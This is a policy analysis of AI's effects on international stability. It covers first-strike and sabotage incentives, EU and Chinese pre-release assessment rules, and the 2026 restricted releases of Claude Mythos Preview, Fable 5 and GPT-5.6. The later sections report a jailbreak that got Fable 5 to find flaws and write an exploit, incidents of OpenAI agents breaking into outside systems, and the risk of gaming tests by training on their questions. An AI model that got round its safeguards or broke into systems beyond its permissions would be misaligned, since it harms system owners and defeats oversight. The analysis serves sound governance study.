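Governments also need time to respond when a secret becomes vulnerable. Peter Shor published a quantum algorithm for breaking encryption in 1994, and the US standards institute announced a competition for resistant methods in 2015. Governments could take that long because no quantum computer could yet break encryption this way. An AI system that found a practical way to break encryption might leave them much less time. Pruet and colleagues therefore warn that studying only existing models gives too little notice. An assessment written just before release would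 have the same problem unless it also covered the next models.

### When a lead tempts a rival to strike first

Pruet and colleagues use a scenario with two countries to show how a lead in AI could cause a war. The country that leads in strategically important AI capabilities can race ahead or enter an agreement that keeps the two roughly equal. The other country, which is permanently behind, can attack the leader's AI programme or wait. The scenario treats each country as a single decision-maker in control of its own AI, although private companies own the leading American systems.

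If AI progress is gradual, the country behind has little reason to attack, because it would lose by attacking and could tolerate the results of waiting. If progress is abrupt and soon gives the leader a decisive advantage, waiting may be worse for the country behind than attacking. The leader wants to keep its lead in both cases, because AI is useful for much more than defence.

The authors make this argument in words and note that game theory could make it formal. The following condition is a simplification and does not come from their paper. Striking looks better than waiting when

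p × L > C

Here p is the chance that the lead becomes decisive, L is the loss to the trailing country if it does, and C is that country's loss from striking, including from any retaliation. The left side is the expected loss from waiting. The condition assumes that a strike would succeed and that a lead that never becomes decisive does no harm. The values in the table are invented.

| Case | p | L | C | p × L | Which looks better |
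|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Gradual progress | 0.05 | 100 | 20 | 5 | Waiting |
| Abrupt progress | 0.5 | 100 | 20 | 50 | Striking |
| Abrupt progress in one narrow field | 0.5 | 30 | 20 | 15 | Waiting |
| The same narrow lead, with cheap covert sabotage | 0.5 | 30 | 4 | 15 | Striking |

In the first two cases, striking looks better once p exceeds C divided by L, or 20 per cent. If a strike had a 60 per cent chance of success, that threshold would rise to about 33 per cent. The narrow cases match what Pruet and colleagues call "spiky" AI, which has extraordinary abilities in a few areas such as cybersecurity. Such a lead might not justify a missile attack but could still prompt sabotage.

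Leaders would act on their own estimates of these quantities, which may be wrong. Karl Mueller makes this point in an essay in *The Artificial General Intelligence Race and International Security* (Kreps, Brundage and colleagues, 2025). Artificial general intelligence, or AGI, roughly means a system that can do a broad range of important tasks at least as well as people. Mueller argues that leaders' beliefs about AGI matter more for stability than how close it is. A developer that exaggerated its new model's power could therefore alarm a rival without changing the military balance. He adds that China's leaders might not want to attack American AI projects anyway, and might prefer to let American companies go first, then copy the results and put them to better use.

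James Fearon argues in the same volume that AGI would not end countries' vulnerability to nuclear attack, which is a reason to think L is smaller than many writers assume. A government could disconnect its command systems from outside networks, use decoys or find other ways to deliver a weapon, and an attacker could never rehearse a disarming strike under real conditions. Invading a country that can still destroy some of the attacker's cities would remain extremely dangerous. If this reduced L in the abrupt case from 100 to 30, p × L would be 15 and waiting would look better. Fearon's argument seems strong on invasion and conquest. It is less reassuring about lesser harms, and he expects AGI to make it easier for small groups to obtain weapons of mass destruction.

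### Deterrence by sabotage

Hendrycks, Schmidt and Wang (2025), in *Superintelligence Strategy*, think the temptation to strike first could help keep the peace. In their view, no major power would let a rival gain sole control of superintelligence (AI vastly better than people at nearly all cognitive tasks) or risk losing control of it. A government that tried to build it first would have to expect others to disable its project, which should deter it from trying. They call this Mutual Assured AI Malfunction (MAIM), after the mutual assured destruction of the nuclear age.

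Their example of an escalation ladder begins with espionage, followed by covert damage to training runs, open cyberattacks on data centres or power plants, and physical attacks. It ends with large-scale attacks and threats against targets unrelated to AI. They think a government could not protect its project at a tolerable cost. Building a data centre deep underground could take three to five times as long as building an ordinary one, and the project would still be exposed to hackers and disloyal staff.

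The threat is credible largely because sabotage demands little of the attacker, but this also makes sabotage tempting when the danger is small. With L at 100, reducing C from 20 to 4 lowers the threshold for striking from 20 to 4 per cent, so even gradual progress would cross it. As precautions, Hendrycks and colleagues propose that governments make the escalation ladder clear to each other, place large data centres far from cities, and allow inspections that distinguish destabilising projects from ordinary consumer services.

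*Superintelligence Deterrence Has an Observability Problem* (2025), a guest commentary in AI Frontiers, objects that governments cannot reliably tell when a rival is approaching the threshold. Under MAIM, a government has to act before its rival has the capability, whereas nuclear deterrence relies on retaliation after an attack. Chips and data centres are imperfect signs of progress, because better algorithms can matter as much. In January 2025, the Chinese company DeepSeek surprised American officials with a model that had cost far less than its American counterparts. Intelligence services could also miss a breakthrough because it came too fast or happened in one of many separate laboratories. Spying on a rival's progress may also look like an attempt to steal its work.

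Another invented calculation shows how much the quality of intelligence matters. Suppose leaders think there is a 5 per cent chance that a rival's project will prove decisive. Their intelligence service raises the alarm for 90 per cent of decisive projects and for 10 per cent of the rest. After an alarm, the chance that the project is decisive is

(0.05 × 0.9) ÷ (0.05 × 0.9 + 0.95 × 0.1) ≈ 32 per cent

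This is above the original 20 per cent threshold, so striking looks better, even though about two in three alarms would be false. The rival's leaders can make the same calculation and may strike first. The commentary still treats MAIM as a useful starting point, and recommends tracking more signs of progress and agreeing on clear thresholds for action.

Analysts disagree about whether a faster race to AGI would be more dangerous. Sarah Kreps argues in her essay for the volume that the greatest danger is a long period of uncertainty before AGI, so a faster and more transparent race might be more stable. Miles Brundage argues that speed is itself dangerous because it leads companies and governments to cut corners on safety and security. Kreps's argument depends on transparency, which competitors have strong reasons to avoid.

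Lonergan doubts that threats can do much to deter the development of superintelligence. A government would struggle to state a clear threat against a capability it cannot define, and the expected benefits might outweigh any punishment. MAIM also rests on the assumptions that there is a recognisable point at which a country has the capability and that its armed forces will use it once it exists. She thinks governments have a better chance of deterring specific uses of military AI, though she allows that threats to data centres, energy supplies or access to chips might influence a rival. She criticises the "hype" about AI transforming deterrence, but her conclusion that the effects will vary is compatible with large effects in particular settings.

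### The case against racing

In *The Manhattan Trap*, Katzke and Futerman (2024) accept for the sake of argument that the first country to develop superintelligence would gain a decisive military advantage. They also assume that governments are rational and know what is at stake. They argue that racing would then defeat its own purpose, because an informed rival would have good reason to attack a superintelligence project before it succeeded.

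They consider three ways to avoid this danger. The rival might not understand the importance of superintelligence, but then there would be no race. The leader might keep its progress secret, but a project of the necessary size would be very hard to hide. Or the rival might hold back because it expected to win, but then the race would be so close that slowing down for safety would risk losing it. Spying creates a further difficulty, because the leader may lose its lead if rivals can steal its research, but rivals who can't steal it have more reason to attack.

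Katzke and Futerman doubt that gradual progress would produce a decisive advantage, since rivals would have time to catch up or intervene. The advantage would have to come from a very rapid leap, which would also leave developers the least time to learn how to control the system. Even if developers did control it, the few people in charge would gain enormous power over their own country. The two-country scenario leaves out this effect on governance.

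OpenAI's 2026 study describes the situation as a trust dilemma, in which each country prefers to hold back if it expects the other to do so, and prefers to race otherwise. In the study's example, read in the way that fits its explanation, each country gets 10 if both hold back and 1 if both race. If only one races, it gets 2 and the other gets 0. If q is the chance that the other country holds back, restraint is worth 10q on average and racing is worth 2q + (1 − q), or q + 1. Restraint is better when q is above one in nine, so even weak verification might be enough to favor restraint.

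The conclusion depends on how leaders value winning alone. If racing alone were worth 9 instead of 2, a country would do better to hold back only if it were more than 50 per cent sure that the other would too. If it were worth 12, racing would always be better, and the trust dilemma would become a prisoner's dilemma. Katzke and Futerman give good reasons to think that even the winner would be in danger, but leaders who are confident that they can control the system may disagree.

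### Telling civilian from military use

Both MAIM and an agreement not to race require governments to recognise a dangerous project. To forecast a model's military effect, an assessor must also know who is using it and for what. The arms control statement on the air-launched cruise missile could begin with the missile's mission, but a general-purpose model has no single mission.

Jane Vaynman and Tristan Volpe, whose earlier work Katzke and Futerman use, explain why this makes arms control difficult. Inspectors have to look more closely when a technology's military and civilian uses are hard to tell apart. This closer inspection reveals more military and commercial secrets if the technology is deeply embedded in a country's economy and armed forces. In the volume by Kreps and colleagues, Vaynman and Volpe place AI in a "dead zone" for arms control because it has both problems. They propose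 that leading states and companies form a cartel to make military AI recognisable through watermarks, separate hardware or distinct safety protocols. Companies might join to gain access to government markets, but a government seeking a secret advantage would have little reason to mark its systems honestly.

Katzke and Futerman agree that the military and civilian uses of general models are nearly indistinguishable. They think a superintelligence project would be different, because it would need the very largest data centres, which satellites can see. They acknowledge that this could change if developers learn to spread training across many sites or train with much less computing. Observers might well see that a very large project exists, but this would not tell them how close it is to success, which a government would need to know when deciding whether to attack.

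Brundage also does not expect externally visible signs alone to show whether a data centre's computing serves civilian or military purposes. He suggests that countries or companies could account for how they use most of their computing, leaving only a small share unexplained. This might reveal a large secret training run, but it would be less useful for detecting military work that needs little computing, such as a few planners using a commercial model to arrange supplies.

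An assessor therefore has to forecast military effects as a range. For a model that is very good at planning deliveries, the low end might include only the armed forces known to have bought it. The high end would assume that every armed force with access uses it as well as the best commercial customers do. The developer could narrow the range with its server records, but an army's supply plan may look much like a supermarket chain's, and the records wouldn't show what users do with downloaded weights. Rival countries would know even less, and cautious planners there are likely to prepare for the high end. The model could therefore provoke a military response even if the armed forces they worry about hardly use it.

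## Mandatory assessments in force in the European Union and China

The European Union and China require companies to assess civilian AI before offering it to the public. These rules are the nearest equivalents in force to a security and stability assessment. The European rules mainly concern what the most capable models could do if people misused them or lost control of them, while the Chinese rules mainly concern what an AI service tells its users.

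### The duties in the EU's AI Act

The AI Act, the EU's general law on AI, puts extra duties on companies that provide general-purpose models "with systemic risk". According to CSET, a research centre at Georgetown University, these companies must evaluate their models, assess and reduce systemic risks, track and report serious incidents, and keep the models and their physical infrastructure secure. These duties took effect on 2 August 2025, and the European Commission gained the power to enforce them a year later. Models already on the market in August 2025 have a longer transition period, according to Arab48's *قانون الذكاء الاصطناعي الأوروبي يدخل اختبار الإنفاذ العملي* (2026).

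The Act presumes that a model carries systemic risk if its training took more than 10²⁵ floating-point operations, which are basic arithmetic steps. The people who drafted the detailed rules assumed that these duties would apply to only about 5 to 15 providers. In a statement on artificialintelligenceact.eu, they doubt that the threshold will stay suitable as more models pass it.

The detailed rules are in the *Code of Practice for General-Purpose AI Models*, published on 10 July 2025. Samwald, Bengio and colleagues (2025) wrote its chapter on safety and security. The Code is voluntary, although the duties it covers are compulsory, and artificialintelligenceact.eu's *Overview of the Code of Practice* (2025) explains that a provider may demonstrate compliance in other ways. Following the Code does not conclusively prove that a company has obeyed the law. Arab48 names OpenAI, Anthropic, Google,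 Microsoft and Mistral among the signatories.

### How a developer assesses a model under the Code

A signatory to the Code must always assess four risks: chemical, biological, radiological and nuclear attacks or accidents; loss of control over the model; large-scale cyberattacks; and harmful manipulation of large populations or important decision-makers. It must also look for other risks to public health, safety, public security, fundamental rights and society as a whole. The Code's examples include concentration of power and threats to democratic processes and economic security. These overlap with the governance part of a security and stability assessment, but the developer decides whether its own model raises them.

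Under Samwald and colleagues' chapter, assessing a model that finds software flaws would go roughly as follows. The developer writes scenarios, such as a criminal group using the model to attack a power grid. It gathers information that does not depend on the model, including past incidents and the abilities of competing models. It then tests its own model, works out how the model's abilities could lead to the harm, and estimates the probability and severity of that harm. The estimate can combine a probability range with a range of damage in euros, but a label such as "moderate" is also enough.

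Next, the developer compares the model with risk tiers it defined in advance, mostly by capability. METR's *Example Safety and Security Framework (Draft)* (2025), a template for companies, includes one such tier for cyberattacks. A model reaches this tier if it can solve, half the time, offensive cybersecurity problems that take a median human expert eight hours. The developer adds a safety margin for flawed tests, later improvements and safeguards that users might get around. The developer may proceed only if it judges the remaining risk acceptable.

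The Code also requires developers to estimate, for each risk with tiers, when they will have a model that passes the highest tier any of their models has reached. This partly addresses the warning in OpenAI's 2026 study that looking only at existing models gives too little notice.

Some of a developer's duties depend on how its model compares with others. A developer need not apply the Code's security measures to a model that is less capable than one whose weights anyone can download, presumably because a thief would gain little by stealing it. Some reporting and access duties also lapse if a model is no riskier than an earlier "safe reference model". Any model released before the chapter was published can serve as that reference if the developer knows it well enough and has no reason to think its risks are unacceptable. The reference model may therefore never have gone through the full assessment.

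### The Model Report

The developer sends its findings to the AI Office, the part of the Commission that supervises general-purpose models, in a Safety and Security Model Report. The main contents are:

- a description of the model, how people have used it and are likely to use it, and the principles it should follow
- the reasons for judging the risks acceptable, the conditions under which those reasons would fail, and how the company reached its decision
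- the risk scenarios and estimates, the test results, and at least five random samples of inputs and outputs from each relevant test
- the safeguards and their limits
- available reports from outside evaluators, or a justification for not using any
- plans for developing the model over the next six months, and any changes the model makes to the wider risk landscape, such as a much cheaper training method

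The second item goes beyond anything in the American arms control statements. It requires the drafter to state what would prove the conclusion wrong, so readers can check the conclusion later.

The AI Office must have access to the report by the time the model goes on the market. If the office considers the company to be acting in good faith, the company can send an interim report and deliver the full one up to 15 business days later. The interim report contains the reasons for proceeding and the changes to the risk landscape, but not the full test results, so a model could be on the market for three weeks before the office sees them. For its most capable models, the company generally has to update the report at least every six months.

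EU rules only partly cover internal deployment. The developer must assess risks throughout a model's life, which begins with the large pre-training run, according to Commission guidelines quoted by METR. The Code's rule on acceptable risk also applies to the developer's own use of the model. But the deadline for the Model Report depends on when the model goes on the market, so a model used only internally has no such deadline.

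The office receives the report without redactions, except for those that national security laws require. This exception could matter a great deal for a security and stability assessment. If the US government classified findings about a model's military uses, an American developer might have to remove them from its report to the office. The public sees even less, because companies publish summaries of their reports only where this is necessary to assess or reduce systemic risk, and may leave out commercially sensitive details.

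### What the Commission can do, and has done

Since 2 August 2026, the AI Office has been able to demand documents, run its own evaluations, require corrective steps and impose fines (Help Net Security, *EU begins enforcing AI Act, putting AI models under the microscope*, 2026). The maximum fine is €15 million or 3 per cent of worldwide annual turnover, whichever is higher, so the percentage applies to companies with a turnover above €500 million.

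The Commission can also take a model off the market. On 11 September 2026, a journalist asked what it could do about incidents in which OpenAI's agents had broken into outside systems. Its spokesman, Thomas Regnier, replied that in extreme cases the Commission could restrict, withdraw or recall a model. Cornelißen (2026) notes in *EU droht KI-Anbietern mit Modell-Rückruf* that the Commission had not previously mentioned a recall publicly in connection with particular incidents.

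The EU's powers under the AI Act are mostly powers to intervene, and the Act does not set up a licensing system. *The EU can now inspect AI models, block market access* (Stan, 2026) reports that the Commission can evaluate a model before release. But the Code of Practice does not require developers to wait for the AI Office's approval.

The office's evaluation unit had 36 staff when enforcement began (Stan, 2026, *EU AI Act enforcement starts Sunday with a 36-person team*). That is between two and seven people for each of the 5 to 15 providers the office supervises, some of which release several models a year. Verdict's *EC begins enforcement of AI Act transparency rules* reports that a Scientific Panel of 60 independent experts supports the office.

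The AI Office sent its first formal requests for information in late August 2026, on 24 August according to Mätzler's *Takeaways for GPAI providers from the AI Office's first requests for information* and on 29 August according to Mondaq's *The European Commission's First Use Of EU AI Act Investigatory Powers*. Mondaq reports that one set of requests, on safety, security, outside evaluation and monitoring after release, went to some developers of the most advanced models, and that a second set, on copyright and training data, went to more than 30 companies. Arab48 instead reports that more than 30 companies, some of them Chinese, sent replies about safety and security, so it is unclear how many companies had to answer questions about safety. By 11 October the Commission was still reviewing the replies and had not announced any breach.

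### Military uses and relations between states

Article 2 of the EU AI Act excludes AI systems sold or used exclusively for military, defence or national security purposes, and leaves the member states' powers over national security untouched. The legislators' reasons, set out in Recital 24, were that the EU treaties reserve national security to the member states and that public international law is a more appropriate framework for military AI. The law firm Mishcon de Reya reproduces both texts.

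The exclusion covers AI systems, but the duties on systemic risk apply to models, so a general-purpose model sold to all kinds of customers seems to remain under the Act even if armies buy it. If a company builds a system on that model solely for a defence ministry, the system falls outside the Act. The boundary is not always clear, because the Act protects "public security" but does not cover "national security". Verfassungsblog, a site on constitutional law, points out that the two are hard to tell apart. For example, a foreign intelligence service that shuts down a European power grid threatens both.

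Effects on relations between states count as systemic risk only if they meet the definition in Article 3(65). The risk must be specific to the capabilities of the most advanced models and able to spread at scale through the companies that build on them. It must also have a significant impact on the EU market, either because of the models' reach or because of actual or foreseeable harm to health, safety, public security, fundamental rights or society.

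The attack on the power grid clearly meets this definition, whoever carries it out. The definition is harder to apply when a government outside the EU lawfully buys access to a model, uses it to collect flaws in a rival's military networks and alarms the rival into raising its nuclear alert level. The immediate effect is on the balance between two foreign states, and it does not spread through products built on the model, although a developer could argue that a war between them would endanger public security in Europe. The definition could perhaps cover such a case, but a developer that left it out of its assessment would have a good defence.

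The Code gives little reason to assess how a state's use of a model might shift the military balance. It lists the "offence-defence balance" as a possible source of risk, along with a model's ability to plan and strategise, but it describes that balance in terms of how many malicious actors might misuse a model and how capable and motivated they are. A defence ministry using the product as the seller intended does not fit this description. The European assessment therefore covers state behaviour when it causes harm that the Code already includes, and a shift in the military balance does not appear to count as a harm in itself.

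### China's security assessment and filing

China adopted the Interim Measures for the Management of Generative Artificial Intelligence Services in 2023. Under these measures, providers of generative AI services with "public opinion properties" or "capacity for social mobilization" must carry out a security assessment and file their algorithms, as Carvao (2026) explains in *Pre-Deployment AI Evaluation Moves From China’s Model To Washington*. The Cyberspace Administration of China, the country's internet regulator, manages the registries of services for the public.

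The Measures govern the services directly, and more practical technical documents support them, according to Conventus Law's *The Basic Requirements for the Security of Generative Artificial Intelligence Services*. China's cybersecurity standards committee published the first version of the assessment rules in February 2024 (available in English as CSET's *Basic Safety Requirements for Generative Artificial Intelligence Services*), and a draft national standard followed in May 2024. The current version, GB/T 45654-2025, took effect on 1 November 2025 (State Administration for Market Regulation, *Cybersecurity Technology*, 2025). GB/T marks a recommended standard, so the legal duty comes from the Measures, but officials use the standard when they handle filings and test services.

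Companies subject to the standard, including Alibaba Cloud, Baidu, Huawei Cloud and DeepSeek, helped draft it, as did a research institute of the Ministry of Public Security. The final version contains much more detail than the 2024 draft on preventing the use of personal information and copyrighted work in training data without permission. A companion standard on labelling data, also from the State Administration for Market Regulation, took effect on the same day.

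The standard lists 31 risks in five groups:

- Eight concern violations of "socialist core values", including incitement to subvert state power, harm to national security or the national image, separatism, terrorism, obscenity and false information.
- Nine concern discrimination, for example by ethnicity, belief, sex or health.
- Five are commercial, such as breaches of intellectual property and trade secrets.
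- Seven concern other people's rights, including privacy, reputation and health.
- Two concern inaccurate or useless answers in services where mistakes are especially dangerous, such as medical information or the control of critical infrastructure.

None of the 31 is a dangerous capability such as finding software flaws or helping to design a pathogen. An answer containing attack code might count as content prohibited by law, but the standard includes no test of how well the model could carry out an attack.

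### The tests and their pass marks

To prepare for the assessment, the company or an outside tester builds a bank of at least 2,000 questions covering all 31 risks, with at least 50 questions for each risk in the first two groups and at least 20 for each of the others. They also build a bank of questions the model should refuse and another of questions it should answer, each with at least 500 questions. The tester then draws random samples from these banks.

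| What the tester checks | Minimum sample | Pass mark |
|---|---|---|
| Training data, by hand | 4,000 items for each type of data, such as text or images | 96 per cent acceptable |
| Training data, by software | 10 per cent of the data | 98 per cent acceptable |
| The model's answers, by hand | 1,000 questions | 90 per cent free of all 31 risks |
| The model's answers, by software | 1,000 questions | 90 per cent free of all 31 risks |
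| Questions the model should refuse | 300 questions | It refuses at least 95 per cent |
| Questions the model should answer | 300 questions | It refuses no more than 5 per cent |

The 90 per cent rule is in the standard's main text, while the other pass marks in the table come from an appendix of reference methods. The main text also bars a company from using a data source if more than 5 per cent of its content is illegal or "unhealthy".

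The 90 per cent pass mark applies to the average over all the risks, so a model can pass while failing completely on one of them. Suppose that 50 of the 2,000 questions concern incitement to subversion. A random sample of 1,000 would contain about 25 of these. A model that gave unacceptable answers only to those 25 would score 97.5 per cent. It could fail four such categories completely and still reach 90 per cent. The refusal test has the same weakness, because a risk with the minimum 20 questions in a bank of 500 would supply about 12 of the 300 sampled, and a model may answer up to 15 questions that it should refuse and still pass.

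The standard suggests using a bank of risky questions to improve the model and then testing it again. If a company trained its model on the questions later used to assess it, a high score might show only that the model had learned those questions.

The company is responsible for meeting these requirements, and the standard also serves as a guide for regulators and outside evaluators. Because the Cyberspace Administration runs the registries, the company's own finding is not final. After an important update, the company must reassess the model in-house.

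### What the two systems protect

The Chinese word *anquan* in the standard's title can mean "safety" or "security". CSET's translators mostly chose "safety", because the text deals more with accidents and unforeseen problems than with deliberate sabotage. In the first group of risks, though, *anquan* largely means the security of the state and the existing political order.

| | European Union | China |
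|---|---|---|
| What brings a company under the rules | A general-purpose model with capabilities at the frontier | A public service that can shape opinion or mobilise people |
| What the assessor examines | Capabilities, tendencies, safeguards and scenarios of large-scale harm | Training data, answers and the running of the service |
| Whom the rules mainly protect | People, institutions and the market in the EU | The state and political order; users, minors and people whose rights an answer might violate |
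| Who judges the result | The developer, though the Commission can intervene | The company first; the state manages the registries |
| Treatment of the military balance | Not on the list of risks | Not on the list of risks |

The EU and Chinese rules take nearly opposite approaches to governance. European developers may have to consider whether a model concentrates power or damages democratic processes. Chinese companies have to prevent a model from undermining the government, but the 31 risks in the Chinese test do not include officials using a model to tighten their control over the population. An assessor who wants to know how a release would affect a government's legitimacy can therefore use the Chinese test only to assess the danger to the government.

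The Chinese method's average pass mark also suits harms such as insults or inaccurate claims, where each bad answer does limited damage. It is a poor measure of severe security risks, since a single working design for a weapon could matter more than a thousand harmless answers. The European use of capability tiers and scenarios fits such risks better, although it requires far more judgement.

Neither the European nor the Chinese assessments cover a model's effect on relations between states. A model that helped a navy plan its operations could pass the Chinese tests, because planning a convoy falls under none of the 31 categories. The same model might not reach any tier in a European developer's framework.

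Chinese practice may move closer to the European approach. The World Internet Conference report, which Zeng and Ó hÉigeartaigh led, recommends setting capability thresholds in advance for harms that may be widespread and hard to reverse. Its contributors came from Alibaba Cloud, Huawei, Tencent and MiniMax, among others. The report does not represent the Chinese government's position.

There is little public evidence that either the European or the Chinese system has made anyone safer. The European duties have been enforceable only since August 2026, and the full Model Reports go to the AI Office. The Chinese standard requires companies to tell users about a service's limitations and the models behind it, but not to publish their test scores. In a note on the State Administration for Market Regulation standard, the CSET translators say it is unclear how enforceable the stricter measures are,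 given fierce competition and rapid model releases in China.

### Self-assessment and political control

The main criticism of the European system is that developers assess their own models. ALLAI's *GPAI COP Policy Analysis* (2025) describes how signatories to the code of practice create their own frameworks for ensuring that the risks from their models are acceptable. They define the risk tiers, run most of the tests and decide whether to proceed with a release from which they stand to earn money. The officials who wrote America's arms control statements had a similar interest in their own programmes.

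The EU rules include several safeguards that the American law lacked. Under the Code, a company has to provide outside evaluators' reports or justify their absence. It is presumed to have allocated responsibility properly if the executive who monitors risk does not also run product development. The Commission can demand more information and test the model itself. Employees can report anonymously to the AI Office, and companies that build on a model can complain about its provider. Members of the public have less recourse. The general complaints tool does not cover the duties on general-purpose models, according to Help Net Security's *How to report an AI Act violation in the EU* (2026).

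CSET argues that the Code's safety and security chapter sets a minimum standard far beyond current industry practice, and AI Frontiers' *How the EU's Code of Practice Advances AI Safety* (2025) expects it to make companies' practices safer. Both judgements were made before enforcement began and are based on the Code's text. Some self-assessment is unavoidable because developers know their models better than 36 officials can. The Code's effect now depends largely on whether the AI Office rejects weak reports, which it had not publicly done by October 2026.

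Critics of the Chinese system object to its purpose. Carvao describes the system as deeply tied to information control, content restrictions and state supervision, and as a blend of safety, industrial strategy and political control. The list of risks supports this view, because "harming the national image" could cover accurate criticism of the government. A model that refuses to discuss such criticism is safer only from the government's point of view.

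One reply is that most of the 31 risks, including discrimination, defamation and violations of privacy, would worry regulators in many countries. Carvao also sees a sound reason for early review in both China and the United States, since enforcement after release may come too late. The standard also limits censorship to some extent. Models have to answer questions about China's political system, history and ethnic groups, so a company can't pass by blocking every sensitive subject.

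This last defence is fairly weak. The model has to answer such questions, but its answers must still avoid all the prohibited content, and under the standard, companies should bring them into line with "mainstream perception" as well as common scientific knowledge. The reply about ordinary harms is stronger, but it does not justify the political categories, because a government could keep the tests for privacy and discrimination without them.

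Self-assessment is a problem in China too, since a company may write the questions, train on similar ones and mark the answers. But China's pass marks are the same for every company, which makes results easier to compare. European developers set their own tiers, so two companies could reach different decisions about equally capable models and both comply with the Code.

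## The restricted releases of Claude Mythos Preview, Claude Fable 5 and GPT-5.6 in 2026

Between April and July 2026, Anthropic and the US government limited access to several new American models because they could find and exploit software flaws. Anthropic kept Claude Mythos Preview from the public in April. In June the Commerce Department restricted two later Anthropic models, Claude Fable 5 and Claude Mythos 5, and the White House then asked OpenAI to hold back GPT-5.6. Developers and officials had plenty of evidence about what the models could do but published very little about how each decision would affect other countries.

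### The evidence behind the April decision

Anthropic's *Project Glasswing* (2026), published on 7 April, announced that only selected defenders would get Mythos Preview, through a programme also called Project Glasswing. Anthropic named eleven partners, including Apple, Google, Microsoft and JPMorganChase, and gave access to more than 40 other organisations that build or maintain critical software. It had no plans to release Mythos Preview generally, but hoped to offer other models of the same class once it had safeguards that could block their most dangerous outputs.

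Anthropic expected similar abilities to spread soon, possibly to people who would not use them safely, and wanted defenders to have a head start. Within a few weeks, Mythos Preview had found thousands of serious flaws unknown to the software's makers, including some in every major operating system and web browser. It found nearly all of them without human guidance. One flaw had been in OpenBSD, an operating system known for its security, for 27 years and let an attacker remotely crash any machine running it. Another had gone unnoticed for 16 years in the video software FFmpeg, in a line of code that automated tests had run five million times.

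The UK's AI Security Institute (AISI), a government body, tested Claude Mythos Preview independently and published its results after the announcement. According to AISI's *Our evaluation of Claude Mythos Preview’s cyber capabilities*, the model completed a simulated 32-step attack on a company network in 3 of 10 attempts. No model had done this before, and AISI estimates that the attack would take a person 20 hours. Mythos Preview averaged 22 steps across the ten attempts, compared with 16 for the next best model, Claude Opus 4.6. It succeeded 73 per cent of the time on expert-level tasks that test one skill at a time.

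Ten attempts is a small sample, and a result of 3 out of 10 is compatible with a true success rate from about 7 to 65 per cent. The simulated network also had no active defenders, and the model faced no penalty for setting off alarms. AISI concluded that Mythos Preview could attack small, weakly defended company networks once it had access to them, but AISI could not say whether the model would succeed against well-defended ones.

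AISI later tested a newer version of Mythos Preview, which completed the 32-step attack in 6 of 10 attempts. The newer version also completed a second simulation, which the earlier version had failed to complete, in 3 of 10 attempts. An assessment of the April version would therefore have gone out of date even though no new model had been released.

In the same round, OpenAI's GPT-5.5 completed the 32-step attack in 3 of 10 attempts, matching the original Mythos Preview. By June, Anthropic was citing GPT-5.5 as a widely available model. On this one test, the baseline had caught up with the restricted model within about two months, although AISI's result does not show how much an ordinary customer could do with GPT-5.5's safeguards in place. Bruce Schneier, a security specialist, goes further in *Anthropic’s Project Glasswing Update* and denies that Mythos finds flaws better than other models.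 AISI's first results are evidence against his claim, but they also suggest that any lead was brief.

### Finding flaws and repairing them

By 22 May, about 50 partners had found more than 10,000 flaws of high or critical severity, according to Anthropic's *Project Glasswing: An initial update* (2026). Mozilla found and fixed 271 flaws in one version of its Firefox browser, more than ten times as many as it had found in an earlier version with Claude Opus 4.6.

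Repairs to open-source software, which volunteers often maintain, went much more slowly. Anthropic estimated that it had reported 530 serious flaws to maintainers, who had repaired 75. Some maintainers asked it to slow down. Anthropic said that the usual 90 days for repairs had not yet passed and that its count probably missed some unannounced repairs.

Patrick Garrity of VulnCheck, a company that sells data on software flaws, checked Anthropic's public ledger nearly five months after the launch. In *The Anthropic Glasswing Receipts Are Starting to Trickle In* (2026), he counted 202 flaws recorded as fixed and 2,096 more reported to maintainers, out of 26,153 that Anthropic claimed to have found. Anthropic's dashboard listed 421 as fixed, and Garrity could not reconcile the two figures. He also found that Claude had overrated the flaws' severity. Among flaws rated by both Claude and the maintainers,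 Claude rated 91.5 per cent as high or critical, while the maintainers rated 51.3 per cent that way.

Garrity's totals seem to cover only Anthropic's own scan of open-source projects, and so to leave out repairs that companies such as Mozilla made to their own products. Still, they are a reason not to judge how much safer software has become by the number of flaws found.

### The government's part in choosing who had access

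The US government became involved in Glasswing within weeks. According to Bloomberg Government's *Anthropic, Trump Officials Meet to Discuss Mythos Access* (2026), the administration was seeking wider access to the model when Anthropic's chief executive, Dario Amodei, visited the White House on 17 April. By the end of April, the White House opposed Anthropic's plan to give about 70 more organisations access, which would have brought the total to about 120. The Next Web's *White House opposes Anthropic’s plan to expand Mythos access to 70 companies* gives security and computing capacity as the reasons.

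In June Anthropic went ahead with a larger expansion, to about 150 new organisations in more than 15 countries. Anthropic's *Expanding Project Glasswing* describes how the company worked closely with the US government for several weeks beforehand, but does not explain how the earlier objection was overcome. The new countries included France, Germany, India, Japan and South Korea, according to a Financial Times report quoted in Glenbrook's *Anthropic Scales Claude Mythos to Critical Infrastructure in 15+ Countries*. All the countries listed are friendly to the United States.

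### The suspension of Fable 5 and Mythos 5

On 9 June Anthropic released Claude Fable 5 to the public and Claude Mythos 5 to a few Glasswing partners. Both use the same underlying model, but Fable 5 has much stronger safeguards. Less than three weeks earlier, Anthropic had written that no company, including itself, had safeguards strong enough for a model of this class. It later explained that it had doubled the staff working on the problem in the month before the launch.

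Three days after the release, Commerce Secretary Howard Lutnick ordered Anthropic to obtain a licence before giving any foreign person access to either model. Anthropic's *Statement on the US government directive to suspend access* (2026) records that the order covered foreigners inside the United States, including the company's own foreign employees. Anthropic could not reliably check users' nationality in real time, so it switched both models off for everyone, including American defenders using Mythos 5.

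The order followed a report by Amazon researchers, who had found a jailbreak (a way around the safeguards) that led Fable 5 to identify several software flaws and, in one case, write code showing how to exploit the flaw. Anthropic's *Redeploying Fable 5* (2026) argues that the jailbreak gave attackers nothing new. In Anthropic's tests, weaker models, including Kimi K2.7 from the Chinese company Moonshot AI, could find the same flaws, and every model tested could reproduce the one exploit.

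If a Chinese model can already do the same work, cutting foreigners off from Fable 5 denies them little. However, Anthropic ran these tests itself and had an interest in the result. Officials could also reasonably worry about what the next jailbreak of Fable 5 would expose, because only its safeguards kept users from the abilities of Mythos 5. Anthropic replied that nobody had found a universal jailbreak, meaning one that unlocks a wide range of dangerous abilities, but acknowledged that someone probably would eventually.

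On 26 June Lutnick allowed Anthropic to restore access to Mythos 5 for a list of approved organisations and their foreign employees. Axios' *Commerce Department greenlights limited return of Anthropic's Mythos* (2026) reports that he reserved the right to change the list at any time and kept the restrictions on Fable 5. He withdrew the controls on both models on 30 June, after 18 days, and Fable 5 returned the next day.

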